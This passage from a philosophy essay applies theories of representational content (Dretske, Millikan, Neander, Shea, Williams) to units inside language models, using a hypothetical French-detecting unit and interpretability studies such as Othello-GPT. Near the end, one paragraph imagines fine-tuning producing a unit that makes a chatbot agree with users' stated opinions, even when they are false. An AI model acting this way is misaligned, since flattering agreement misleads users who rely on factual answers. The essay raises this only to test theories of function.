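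Accented letters activate the French unit, and the unit raises the probability of French words. For "and", the two sides of the role match, because the premises you need to infer *C*(*P*, *Q*) are exactly the conclusions you can draw from it. Here they don't match, since accents alone don't justify expecting French. One could say that the unit has a content that English has no word for, something like "accents, so expect French". This describes the network accurately, but it makes error impossible, because a unit with that content does what its content specifies when it raises the probability of French words on a Spanish recipe.

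A role theorist therefore has to treat some of the connections as mistakes, and it isn't clear how to choose them. Block illustrates this with Saul Kripke's example of someone who answers "5" to 57 + 65. He may have added wrongly, or he may mean by "+" a function that agrees with addition everywhere else but gives 5 here. The suggestion to idealise, as physicists do when they ignore friction in stating the law of free fall, doesn't settle the choice. The unit represents French if we ignore its firing on Spanish, and accented letters if we ignore its boost to French words.

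How the unit combines with others can settle whether it represents French or accents. Suppose another unit fires on ñ and ¿, and later layers stop raising the probability of French words whenever it is active. The first unit is then one piece of evidence about the language among others, as we would expect from a unit for accents. Suppose instead that nothing overrides the first unit, and everything in the model that depends on a passage being French (which article comes next, how to write a date, whether a translation is needed) depends on it. Then "French" explains its role better. The table of firings doesn't include this information, but a researcher could get it by activating units in pairs and measuring the effect on the output.

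### Holism

If every connection counts towards a unit's role, changing any weight changes the role of every unit whose causes or effects pass through that weight. Those units are part of other units' roles, so the change presumably alters every content in the network. Training changes the weights at every step, so no unit would keep its content from one step to the next. A French unit in one model could never have the same content as a French unit in another. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this objection to theories of human meaning in 1992, and argued that a view with this consequence rules out a workable psychology.

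One of Block's proposals is to count only some of the connections, such as those that explain the rest of the unit's use. Suppose a unit feeds into 10,000 later units, and a researcher finds that 12 of these connections account for 95% of its effect on the model's predictions. Those 12 could fix the content, and changes elsewhere in the network would not affect it. Philosophers have worried that this requires a distinction between what is true by meaning and what is merely true, which W. V. Quine attacked. Block answers that an inference can help fix a meaning without being true by meaning. A more practical problem for networks is that the 12 connections that matter on French novels may not be the 12 that matter on computer code, so the content would depend on the researcher's choice of texts.

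The other reply is to settle for similar content rather than identical content. If removing the unit lowers the probability of French words by 0.400 before a training step and by 0.399 after it, the content is similar enough for any purpose in interpretability. This seems to me the better reply for successive versions of one model, where it's obvious which units correspond. It is harder to apply to two models trained separately. Comparing the roles of two units requires first matching up the units around them, which requires comparing those units' roles too, so one ends up comparing two whole networks of relations at once.

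Fodor and Lepore also argued that roles don't combine as meanings should. Someone who thinks that rattling snakes are especially dangerous will infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", perhaps for reasons unrelated to her inferences about rattling things or about snakes. Similarly, the effect of two active units together in a neural network often differs from the sum of their separate effects. Block suggests, on the holist's behalf, counting behaviour in combination as part of the role. But 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs, and even more triples, and no short label could summarise a role like that.

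### Structure-preserving mappings

William Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, describes how an item in one domain corresponds to an item in another when both play the same role in their own domains. Structural theories of content apply this idea with the world as one of the domains.

A structure-preserving mapping assigns to each internal vehicle *v* some external thing *m*(*v*), in such a way that a relation *R* among the vehicles matches a relation *S* among the things:

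*R*(*v*₁, *v*₂) holds exactly when *S*(*m*(*v*₁), *m*(*v*₂)) holds.

For example, suppose a network's activation along some direction is 0.2 for text about the French Revolution, 0.5 for text about the First World War and 0.9 for text about the first Moon landing. The relation "greater than" among the activations then matches the relation "later than" among the events. The activations needn't themselves be early or late, because only the relations have to match. This avoids the old difficulty that a thought about a tiger is nothing like a tiger.

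Robert Cummins argued in *Interpretational Semantics* that representation can't just consist in covarying with the world if it is supposed to explain how a system gets into states that covary with the world. By 1996 he had adopted a structural theory, in which a representation's structure fixes what it represents, while its use fixes what the system is applying it to. Someone who uses a map of Toronto to navigate Montreal has an accurate map but is misapplying it. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) also ground content in structure, and add that the system has to interpret the vehicles. Shea requires the system to exploit the structural correspondence.

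Shea's main example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active in one location. When two locations are adjacent, their cells excite each other strongly and tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the network of cells runs offline, and the rat finds the shortest route to its goal by using the links between cells in place of the distances between locations.

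A single unit that is either on or off has hardly any structure, so a structural theory can't settle what the French unit represents on its own. It might settle what a group of vehicles represents. Italian is closely related to French and uses few accents, while Vietnamese is unrelated to French and uses many. Suppose a researcher finds a separate direction in the model for each of the three languages. The arrangement matches how the languages are related if the French direction lies nearer to the Italian one, and how they look on the page if it lies nearer to the Vietnamese one.

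### Newman's problem

Structural theories all require something more than shared structure, because structural correspondences are too easy to find. This point goes back at least to M. H. A. Newman's 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell. Given a set of vehicles with a relation *R* among them, any collection with the same number of things can be paired with the vehicles at random. If we define *S* as the relation that holds between two things exactly when *R* holds between their paired vehicles, the mapping preserves structure perfectly. So if we know only that some vehicles share a structure with some things, we know only that there are enough of the things.

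Ten city vectors can be paired with ten cities in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and each pairing preserves *some* relation. Suppose a model places Canberra where Sydney should be. This is an error under the usual pairing, but swapping the two cities in the mapping makes it correct. The shuffled map is another instance of the contrived condition in the French unit's table.

The obvious reply is to allow only relations that we already recognise, such as distance or temporal order. This helps a lot, because a randomly shuffled map of ten cities won't preserve distances, but some ambiguity remains. If *R* and *S* are both "lies between", reading a timeline backwards preserves them. And if two domains have the same structure, Goldstein and Levinstein point out, structure doesn't determine which one a state refers to. A few labelled examples can settle such cases, as they did with GPT-3 and the grids,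 but then structure alone isn't fixing the content.

Søgaard notes that language models arrange the words of different languages so similarly that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from two vector spaces without any translated pairs. This would be impossible if every way of lining up the two spaces were equally good. So when the vehicles are numerous and the relation is fixed in advance, very few mappings fit. Søgaard calls the result evidence of only weak referential semantics, since it connects a model's representations to other representations. Landau and Keren's point, that two systems can agree about similarity without their states being about any particular thing, still applies.

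### Exploiting a structure

Iwan Williams (2025) gives the fullest application of Shea's idea to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. He divides exploitation into two conditions.

*Causal sensitivity* requires the system's processing to respond to the internal relation. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and under some mapping their hues may match relations among things in a person's surroundings. But nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue between neurons, so the hues don't represent anything. *Success relevance* requires the system's performance on its tasks to depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the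 distances between its own states, the asteroids don't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

Together these conditions rule out most of Newman's mappings, because sensitivity determines which internal relation counts and success relevance determines which external things it is mapped to. For example, making a model's city vectors fit a randomly shuffled map more closely would presumably make the model worse at geography.

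There is some evidence that language models meet the sensitivity condition. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on prompts that ask for the capital of Poland after giving Paris as the capital of France. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations, without which it would have output "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers inserted the same vector while the model processed other prompts, its output changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the ranking of possible outputs. So models seem to rely, some of the time, on a fixed offset between the vectors for countries and those for capitals, though the details are unclear.

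### The Othello board

Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves, is still the clearest case of an exploited structure in a network. A probe can read the board from its activations, which is evidence that the activations correspond to the board, and interventions provide evidence that the model uses this correspondence. The researchers took the part of the activations from which a probe read a given square's state, changed it to the value for a different state (white instead of black, say), and let the remaining layers run. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal in the actual game. This also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so the model can't have been looking up positions it had seen in training.

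A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Later layers must therefore respond to how the squares relate to one another. If we shuffled the mapping between vehicles and squares, we would predict the wrong changes after an intervention. Requiring that the network use the relations among its vehicles solves almost all of Newman's problem in this case.

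Relations among internal states and the effects of interventions don't fully determine what those states represent. Othello looks the same after a half-turn of the board, which keeps every line a line and leaves the same colours on the four starting squares. If we map the vehicle for F5 to the square C4, and every other vehicle to its opposite square in the same way, all the relations hold and interventions have the predicted effects, provided that we read the move names in the same rotated way. This mapping is ruled out by the fact that people use "F5" to name F5, but no experiment on the network's structure would reveal that fact about their notation.

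Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, acknowledge that careful studies of the model found that it uses a variety of brittle heuristics alongside its internal board. Goldstein and Levinstein also report that Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised stricter tests covering games, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that networks that passed the existing tests had internal models of varying coherence. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that this is typical. Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep networks often have internal models that track real regularities, but their competence is spread over many fragments that are each reliable locally.

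### Maps of places and dates

Language models contain something like a map and a timeline. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the Llama-2 models the names of places and events and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict where each place is and when each event happened, then tested the probes on held-out names. For Llama-2-70b, the largest model, the predictions from layer 50 form a recognisable world map and put the events in roughly historical order. The same directions work for cities and for landmarks, and rewording the prompt makes little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track position or date.

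This is good evidence of a correspondence, but the training text may already have contained it in an equally accessible form. Li and colleagues give a definition that makes this worry precise. Let *w* be a state of the world, let α be the process that turns it into input, let *f* be the network's computation up to some layer, and let *g* be a probe. The layer contains a world model if there is some function φ, which simplifies the world, such that

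*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

In the Othello case, α turns a game into a list of moves, and φ gives the colours of the squares. Without further limits the definition is empty, because we could choose any *g* and define φ as whatever makes the equation true, which is Newman's trick in different notation. To prevent this, *g* and φ must both come from classes of simple functions, such as linear probes and properties a person can describe.

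They also call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Statistics of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many relations, including that between countries and capitals. Simple projections of those counts do nearly as well as word vectors trained on them. Li and colleagues therefore think more work is needed to show that the place and date maps are learned world models. The case for Othello-GPT seems stronger, because a list of moves doesn't state which discs have since changed colour.

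Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models use such maps. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates while the model completed a sentence about which country the city is in. Pushing away made the answers much worse, and pushing towards made them slightly better. The researchers suspect the improvement was small because the models were already close to the best they could do.

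### What counts as success for a model that only handles text

Williams doesn't think this is enough to show that the models represent places. The match between activations and real geography could be a side effect of a match with something else, such as the statistics of how people use place names, which mirror geography. If the model exploits those statistics, then they, rather than the match with geography, explain its success. Chen and colleagues changed how well the activations fitted the real map, but not how well they fitted rival structures.

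He also raises the difficulty of saying what counts as success for a system whose inputs and outputs are all text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, the news hardly spreads, and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model with unchanged weights answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name capitals, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most probable next token. Success relevance gives different results depending on which task we choose, and both descriptions of the task fit everything the model does.

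To choose between them, Williams borrows Shea's criterion that success is whatever outcome the system's history has stabilised. Basic training rewards only the match between predicted and actual tokens, so it doesn't select against false text when that is the more probable continuation. Human raters prefer helpful and honest answers, so training on their ratings can select against an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that a model with only basic training has the task of predicting tokens, while models also trained on ratings can have tasks that involve getting facts right. By this standard, Chen and colleagues used the wrong measure, because they scored answers against the facts even though neither of their models had been trained on human ratings.

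A model whose only task is prediction could still represent real geography, because doing so could help it predict. To predict what someone with a poor knowledge of capitals will write, a model might start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth, or it might rely on word statistics throughout. Williams proposes to test which it does by changing the geometry of a layer in two ways, once to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and once to fit the statistics. These differ in cases like Australia, which probably occurs more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If one change improves performance more, on the measure appropriate to that model's training, this indicates that the model exploits the corresponding structure. He concludes that text-only models could represent the world on a structural theory, but that nobody has yet done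 the experiment that would show they do.

Exploitation therefore answers most of Newman's problem, but only with the help of facts that aren't structural, such as what the system's task is, which Williams takes from its training history. A critic could fairly ask how much of the content still comes from structure. Structure does seem to matter for the detail, since it explains why a model that misplaces one city will also get that city's neighbours wrong. But which cities the map represents, and whether it represents cities rather than their names, depends on the task.

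## Teleosemantic theories: content as what a unit was selected to do

Williams used a model's training history to determine its task, and teleosemantic theories also use history to determine what its internal states represent. They hold that what a state represents depends on its function, in the sense in which a heart's function is to pump blood. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for animals, whose parts get their functions from natural selection, so applying them to the French unit requires deciding whether training a network is the right kind of selection.

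### Functions and error

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that F is a function of a thing if F is a consequence of the thing's being there, and the thing is there because it does F. Hearts pump blood, and there are hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Hearts also thump, but that isn't why animals have them. Philosophers call a function that depends on this sort of history an etiological function.

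Wright's definition is too broad. In two standard counterexamples that Shea repeats, a small rock keeps its place on a river bed because it holds a larger rock in place above it, and a leaky gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons anyone who comes near enough to fix it. Later definitions require a more specific history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander defines the functions of an organism's part as only those things that earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes for such parts. Other definitions count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from wings but aren't for flying.

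Unlike a causal role, an etiological function can belong to an item that can't perform it. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. This allows for misrepresentation, which the informational theories couldn't do. Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If Joan's state has the function of indicating cats, it keeps that function when a fox triggers it, so it misrepresents the fox as a cat.

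Selection also explains why representation runs in one direction even though correlation is symmetric. A map of Toronto represents the streets, and not the reverse, because someone adjusted the map to fit the streets.

Functions can be hard to determine, though. Dretske's own example was a kind of ocean bacterium with internal magnets, which pull it towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where it thrives. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacterium, it swims up and dies. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, the bacterium seems to have made a mistake. But their function might be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked correctly.

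### What the frog's visual state represents

Most of this debate has been about frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly. The state in its visual system that triggers the tongue could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Selection doesn't obviously determine which, because responding to small dark things, catching them and being fed by them all helped the frog's ancestors survive.

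Ruth Millikan starts from what the state's consumer does with it. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and selection has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beaver is the producer and the neighbours who dive for cover are the consumers. The slap means danger because diving helped the neighbours' ancestors when there was danger. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that shoots the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to feed the frog. Frogs still have this mechanism because it fed their ancestors when there was food where the tongue went, so the state represents frog food.

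This account doesn't need conditions under which the state is a certain sign of food, because the state only has to have coincided with food often enough to be useful. It also avoids making the state about the frog's own retina, since a retinal image doesn't nourish the frog.

On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for that sensitivity. Its state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. Neander adds that the state represents the object rather than the light on the retina because selection favoured the response to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at an inedible pellet hasn't misrepresented what it sees, but a brain-damaged frog that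 snaps at an experimenter's hand has.

Paul Pietroski illustrates the difference with an invented case. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Neander's theory the state means red. On Millikan's theory it means that there are no snorf here, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

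Pietroski thought this a serious problem for Millikan, who accepts the result. She replies that what a state represents needn't be what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, because being nutritious is not a visible property. Neander's best argument is that the sciences of perception need her kind of content. They explain how the visual system gets from light to edges, shapes and movement, and only then to anything useful, so a theory that goes directly to what is useful gives them the wrong starting point. Millikan and Neander both seem to have a point, and they may be explaining different things.

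### Shea's task functions

Shea assigns functions to whole systems and asks how their internal parts help to perform them. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and external conditions, and either the outcome has a history that stabilised it or somebody designed the system to produce it. The stabilising history must be natural selection, learning from feedback, or having helped an organism to stay alive.

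He illustrates this with a toy vehicle that moves along a line. One internal register, *r*, correlates with its distance from the start. Another, *t*, holds a fixed value. The vehicle computes δ = *t* − *r* and sets its speed from δ, so it stops when *r* equals *t*, at a place *T*. Now suppose *t* at first changes at random, until the vehicle happens to stop at a power source and recharge, which fixes *t* from then on. Getting to *T* has become a task function through learning. The learning explains why the vehicle goes to *T*, and the registers explain how it gets there. If noise in *r* later makes the vehicle stop short, it has failed because *r* misrepresented its position.

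On Shea's account, a state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state explains how the system performs its task function. A set of states can also get its content from matching a structure, when that match explains the performance. This puts Shea nearer to Millikan than to Neander, but he doesn't require a separate consumer for each state. That matters for transformers, where every later layer can read the same vector and no single part of the network is a unit's consumer.

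### Whether gradient descent is selection

Networks learn by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on some text and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next. It then calculates, for every weight *w*, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

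*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η sets the size of the step.

To see what this does to the French unit, take *w* to be the strength of its connection to French words, and simplify the network's task to guessing whether the next words are French. Let *p* be the probability it gives to French when the unit fires. With a firing of fixed size, the derivative for one passage is *p* − 1 if the passage is French and *p* if it isn't. Of the 135 passages on which the unit fires, 90 are French, so the total is

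90(*p* − 1) + 45*p* = 135*p* − 90.

This is negative while *p* is below two thirds, so training strengthens the connection until the network gives French a probability of two thirds whenever the unit fires. The connection has its strength because of what it did on earlier passages, which fits Wright's pattern.

Training still differs from natural selection, because it changes a single network rather than a population of networks that compete and reproduce. Justin Garson has argued for a looser notion of selection that requires only that some items persist while others don't, even if none of them makes copies. He had in mind the way a brain keeps some connections and loses others. Shea's definition already covers learning from feedback, and he has said that his kind of account applies equally to deep neural networks. So the lack of reproduction isn't a serious obstacle on most versions of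 teleosemantics.

A better objection is that gradient descent never tries out the alternatives. It calculates what a slightly different weight would have done, whereas etiological functions are supposed to depend on what actually happened. Shea rejects functions that depend on what would be beneficial, because almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances. But the derivative is calculated for particular passages that the network actually processed, and the weight changed because of the result, so this seems close enough to learning from one's mistakes.

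An item's function is what it was selected for, so the harder question is what training selects *for*. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection of something from selection for it using a child's toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves. The smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for smallness, because the balls got through by being small.

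Gradient descent suits this distinction better than natural selection does in one way. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so a useless trait can spread because it comes along with a useful one. A derivative measures the effect of a single weight with the others held fixed, so the loss gradient doesn't change a weight that makes no difference to the loss, even when the weights beside it are changing. But the derivative doesn't describe the weight's contribution. The French unit's input weights grew because they made the unit fire on é, which made French words more probable, which lowered the loss. As with the frog, selection was for every step in this chain.

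### What training selected the French unit to do

Suppose that when the unit fires on a French passage, its effect on later layers lowers the loss by 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one). This means that the network gives the actual continuation about 1.5 times as much probability as it otherwise would. When the unit fires on a passage that isn't French, the loss rises by 0.3 nats, which cuts the probability of the continuation by about a quarter. Over the 1,000 passages the unit's net benefit is

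90 × 0.4 − 45 × 0.3 = 36 − 13.5 = 22.5 nats,

so training keeps it. It would go on doing so until there were 120 false alarms to set against the 90 French passages. (In the simplified model above, these figures correspond to the unit's raising the probability of French from about 0.35 to 0.51, so training would still be strengthening the connection.)

On a producer-based theory like Neander's, the unit represents accented letters. The earlier layers respond to accents and, by Dretske's test, are not sensitive to French, so training can't have selected them for that sensitivity. On this theory, the unit misrepresents 2 passages in 1,000.

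Someone might use Neander's extra condition against this. The accents are there because the writer is using French, so perhaps training favoured the response to accents as a means of responding to French, just as evolution favoured the frog's response to light as a means of responding to the object. But the obvious parallel is the frog's relation to flies. Flies also cause small dark shapes on a frog's retina, yet Neander denies that the frog represents flies, because its visual system can't tell them from other things of that shape, just as the unit can't tell French from accented Portuguese.

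On Millikan's theory the unit represents French. Its consumers are the later layers, whose function is to give high probability to the tokens that come next. The unit helped them do this on 90 passages that were French and hindered them on 45 that were not, so the condition that explains why training kept the arrangement is that the text was French. Those 45 passages are false alarms, and the unit also misses 10 French passages. Shea's account gives the same result. The unit correlates more strongly with accents than with French, but the correlation with accents lowers the loss only because accented passages tend to be French.

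The contrast can be tested on Spanish. If accents were what helped, the unit would lower the loss on accented Spanish too, and it raises it. (This assumes that later layers use the unit only to make French words more probable. If some of them used it to make accented letters more probable in any language, there would be a benefit on Spanish as well, and a theory that goes by consumers might have to give the unit two contents.)

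The consumer's history differs from the frog's because the 45 false alarms also shaped the connection. They are the reason it settles at a probability of two thirds rather than near certainty. One could argue that the unit's content is "there is a two-thirds chance that this is French". A unit with that content would be right about the passages as a whole and wrong about none of them individually, so the false alarms would no longer count as errors. Millikan can answer that only the successes explain why the connection exists, while the false alarms explain why it isn't stronger. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on separating two effects that gradient descent adds together.

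Another old objection to Millikan is that her theory assigns contents that are too specific. A fly feeds a frog only if it isn't infected and no crow is nearby, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food, with no crow". Likewise, the unit helps only if the French isn't about to give way to an English quotation. Millikan replies that for the frog's state to mean this, its producer would have to be sensitive to something that carries information about crows, and a frog's visual system isn't. By this test the unit can represent French, because it responds to accents, which carry information about French, but its content doesn't include the absence of a coming quotation, because nothing that activates it carries information about that.

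Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept that there may be no single right answer about the frog. Both answers about the unit are still useful. "Accented letters" predicts when the unit will fire on unfamiliar text, such as Vietnamese, and "French" explains why the network has the unit and why the unit makes French words more probable. The two theories would give the same answer for a unit that fired on French because of many different cues, since a producer-based theory could then reasonably count French as what the earlier layers respond to.

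### Accidents and copies

Because a network starts with random weights, some units will correlate with something interesting by chance. Suppose one fires mostly on French from the start, and no later layer responds to it. The loss never depends on this unit, so training never selects for it and it has no function, even though a probe would find it. Teleosemantic theories clearly imply that such a unit represents nothing, which is a sensible result. Shea's requirement that the stabilising be *systematic* excludes a related case, in which a unit happened to help on one odd batch of text and never again.

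Redundant units are a harder case. Early in training, our unit may lower the loss by 22.5 nats per 1,000 passages. Later a better French detector forms, and removing the old unit no longer affects the loss. The old unit is then like an emu's wings, which still exist because of what they once did. If only recent selection counts, it has lost its function. Selection is still maintaining the unit if training restores its weights after a slight disturbance. This test requires little knowledge of the unit's history.

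The best-known objection to all historical theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical replica of Davidson formed by chance when particles collide in a swamp. It talks to his friends and seems to have opinions about philosophy. But it has no evolutionary or personal history, so its parts have no etiological functions. The standard theories therefore imply that none of its states is about anything, which most people find hard to believe.

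The neural network equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights exactly. A copy of a trained network doesn't qualify, because it has those weights as a result of the original's training. Nobody will come across a matching random file, since even a network with 1,000 eight-bit weights has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible settings. But every probe, ablation and steering experiment would give the same results on that file as on the trained network. So if content depends on history, experiments on the finished weights can't settle by themselves what a unit represents, even in an ordinary network.

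Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman's states have no content, and argue that the contrary intuition is unreliable because in real life nothing so intricate arises without a history. David Papineau answers that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. On Shea's more moderate view, a swamp monkey's states have no content when it first appears, because nothing yet makes reaching a grape a success and reaching fifteen degrees to the right of it a failure. Once it has eaten a few grapes and learned from doing so, success and failure differ and its states begin to have content.

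That answer works less well for networks. A monkey goes on learning, but most deployed language models have fixed weights, and they aren't organisms that keep themselves alive. A file of random weights would therefore never get functions the way the monkey does. But it could get them if people tried out many such files and kept the one that answered questions well, because they would then have selected its parts for whatever those parts did to make the answers good.

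### Fine-tuning and tasks set in the prompt

Further training can also change what a network is selected to do, as when a company fine-tunes a text predictor on people's ratings of its answers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) agree with Williams that this kind of training can give a model functions that involve the world, and add that text prediction alone may do so in limited domains. For the French unit, fine-tuning might produce a new connection that makes the model reply in French when the unit fires. The unit would then have a second function, and French replies to Spanish users would be a new kind of evidence that it is making errors.

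But if all the rated conversations in fine-tuning are in English, the unit never fires, and no gradient reaches it through the loss. Only the earlier training has selected it, so it seems right to say that it keeps its old content, as a tool keeps its use while it sits in a drawer. A theory based only on the most recent stage of training would wrongly imply that the unit had lost that content.

Shea allows functions with different origins to conflict within one system. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres directly has acquired a task function through learning that evolution would have selected against. A fine-tuned model could similarly contain units that help it predict text but make its answers worse.

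Tasks that a user sets in the prompt are harder still for teleosemantic theories, because no weights change. Suppose someone gives a model ten passages labelled "blick" or "not blick", and all the blick passages are in French with accents. The model then labels an eleventh. Some part of its activations now separates blicks from the rest, but training never selected anything for detecting blicks.

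Millikan's theory can explain the content of new items in two ways. A new item can derive its function from the mechanism that made it, and a system of signals can have a rule that covers new cases. Honeybees, for example, dance to show one another where nectar is. The length and direction of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of the flowers, so a dance for a place where no bee has ever fed still has a definite content.

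How definite a derived function is depends on the learning mechanism. Human infants have an evolved tendency to learn faces, so when a baby learns a new one, the resulting state has the function of tracking that person. Shea contrasts this with classical conditioning, whose evolved function is only to track something useful that goes with a pattern in the input. A language model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt seems more like conditioning. Its function is to continue whatever pattern the prompt contains, and if ten passages labeled "blick" are all both French and accented, the word could mean either. If the eleventh is in Spanish and the model labels it a blick, training history doesn't determine whether this was a mistake. If the user then corrected the model and it adjusted, that would be feedback of the kind Shea's definition requires, even though the weights stayed the same.

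### Deployment functions

The user knew what she meant by "blick". In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Iwan Williams argues that intentions like hers are a better basis for content in AI systems than training history is. AI systems are artefacts, and what an artefact is for normally depends on what people make it or use it for. A system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. On this view, the model that goes on naming Warsaw after Poland has moved its capital to Kraków would have failed if people are using it to find out about capitals.

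It is harder to explain how a system's parts get their functions than how the whole system does, because nobody designed parts such as the French unit. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks don't have functions that derive from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how those components work. Williams replies that engineers don't need such beliefs. Ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these plates, but Williams argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because it contributed to the durability the Romans wanted. In the same way, he holds, a network component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

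Williams judges accounts of function by three criteria. An account should be normative, so that a component can malfunction and not merely have a different effect. It should allow for misrepresentation, and it should be relevant to what interpretability researchers are trying to explain. He thinks etiological functions meet the first two criteria but not the third, because researchers mostly want to know why a model succeeds or fails at its current use and how to fix it, and the model's history is often irrelevant to those questions.

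This seems right about much of the field's work. It also avoids the Swampman problem, since the random file would have functions as soon as someone used it. It isn't circular for artefacts if people's intentions get their content in some other way. But it can't be the basic account of where content comes from, so Shea, who also lets design confer task functions, sets those functions aside when he explains content that doesn't derive from anyone's thoughts.

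The two approaches give different answers when people use a model for something other than its training task. Shea mentions a glow worm that someone turns into a light-sensitive switch for the heating, and whose new function has nothing to do with its evolution. Imagine that two companies deploy the same language model. One uses it to send letters in French to French-speaking staff, and the other uses it to find records with accented letters, which its old database can't store. In the first company the unit's job seems to be to indicate French, and it makes 55 errors in 1,000. In the second its job is to indicate accents, and it makes 2. The weights, training and activations are the same in both. On a historical theory, the unit has the same content in both companies, whichever that is, and the second company has found a new use for it.

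Even for the first company, deployment doesn't fully settle the unit's content. The unit helps sort letters by indicating French, but it is equally true that it helps by indicating accents, which are a good enough guide to French. Williams's example of concrete, if anything, supports the second description, because the function he gives the minerals is the small-scale thing they do, not the resulting durability. The choice between the producer's side and the consumer's side therefore comes up again, with the company's purpose in place of the training loss.

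Etiological theories seem to do better than Williams's definition when training produces a unit that nobody wants. Suppose the people who rated a chatbot's answers preferred those that agreed with them, and fine-tuning produced a unit that fires when a user has stated an opinion and makes agreement more probable. The company deploys the chatbot to answer factual questions. On an etiological theory, the unit has the function of indicating the user's opinion, and it makes the answers worse by performing that function well. On Williams's definition, the unit has no deployment function, and apparently no content, because it doesn't contribute to answering factual questions. Yet a researcher who wants to know why the chatbot agrees with false statements will want to say that this unit represents what the user thinks. Williams could reply that some people do use chatbots for agreement, which would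 give the unit a deployment function. But the explanation of the wrong answers doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone wants the agreement.

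## Deflationary and sceptical views: content as the researcher's description

The French unit has different contents on different theories. It represents accented letters by Dretske's test and on Neander's theory, and French on Millikan's and Shea's. On Williams's definition, its content depends on what people use the model for. But all of these philosophers could agree about when the unit fires, what later layers do with it and how training changed each weight. Deflationists think that once people agree on these facts, the only remaining question is which description is most useful.

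### Why there might be no further fact

Accents almost completely account for when the unit fires, so learning that an accented passage is French hardly helps you predict the firing. Whether the firing is useful depends on the language, and once you know the language, learning about the accents doesn't improve the prediction.

Both of these facts are objective, but to get a single content from them, one must also assume that either the causes or the benefits determine content. It's hard to see what measurement could provide evidence for either assumption.

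Frances Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, makes a similar argument against Shea. Small dark things feed a frog only because they tend to be flies, so an explanation that cites the frog's sensitivity to dark things must also cite their correlation with flies. Shea holds that content is fixed only by the correlation that needs no such addition. Egan replies that the frog exploits the correlation with dark things and the correlation with flies equally, and that we prefer the shorter explanation because we have already decided to explain how the frog gets food.

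Shea answers that explanatory relations are objective, as other sciences also assume. He seems right that more than taste is involved, since the unit's benefit disappears on accented Spanish. But this shows only which condition the benefit depends on. Egan can accept it and still ask why that condition should be the content, when the condition that makes the unit fire is just as real.

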